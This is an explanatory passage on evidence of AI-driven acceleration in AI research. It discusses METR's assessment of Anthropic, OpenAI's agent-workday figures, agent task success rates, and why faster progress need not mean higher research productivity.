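*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused more than half of the acceleration, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also noted that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

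The pace of progress can double while research productivity falls. Suppose a company spends 100 units a year on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and its models gain 10 points a year on a capability index. If it later spends 400 units a year and its models gain 20 points a year, progress per unit of spending has halved. Progress per human researcher may still have risen, because AI agents now do part of the work. METR's finding is therefore evidence that AI speeds up research, but not an estimate of r.

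In a broader METR report from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. The results suggest that the gains are uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check but did worse where success is a matter of judgement. The models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. If researchers spend much of their time on work that requires judgement, faster coding will speed up their research by less than the coding scores suggest.

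OpenAI's figures mostly describe research activity. In September 2026, its AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human researcher. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) also warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures. Agent time counts as research effort, so if it increased without faster progress, research productivity would fall.

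In November, OpenAI reported that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

The time saved depends on how long researchers spend checking the agent's work. If a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes, a success rate of 46% saves an average of 53 minutes per task. If checking takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses an average of 7 minutes.

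OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) lists lines of code, experiments and a capability index as outputs. Code and experiments are steps towards better software, and a company can produce more of both without making faster progress. The capability index comes closer to measuring progress, but it also rises when OpenAI trains larger models. To calculate research productivity from the index, one would have to subtract the effect of training compute and divide the rest by everything OpenAI spends on research, including agents, which cost up to $23,000 a day for some researchers.
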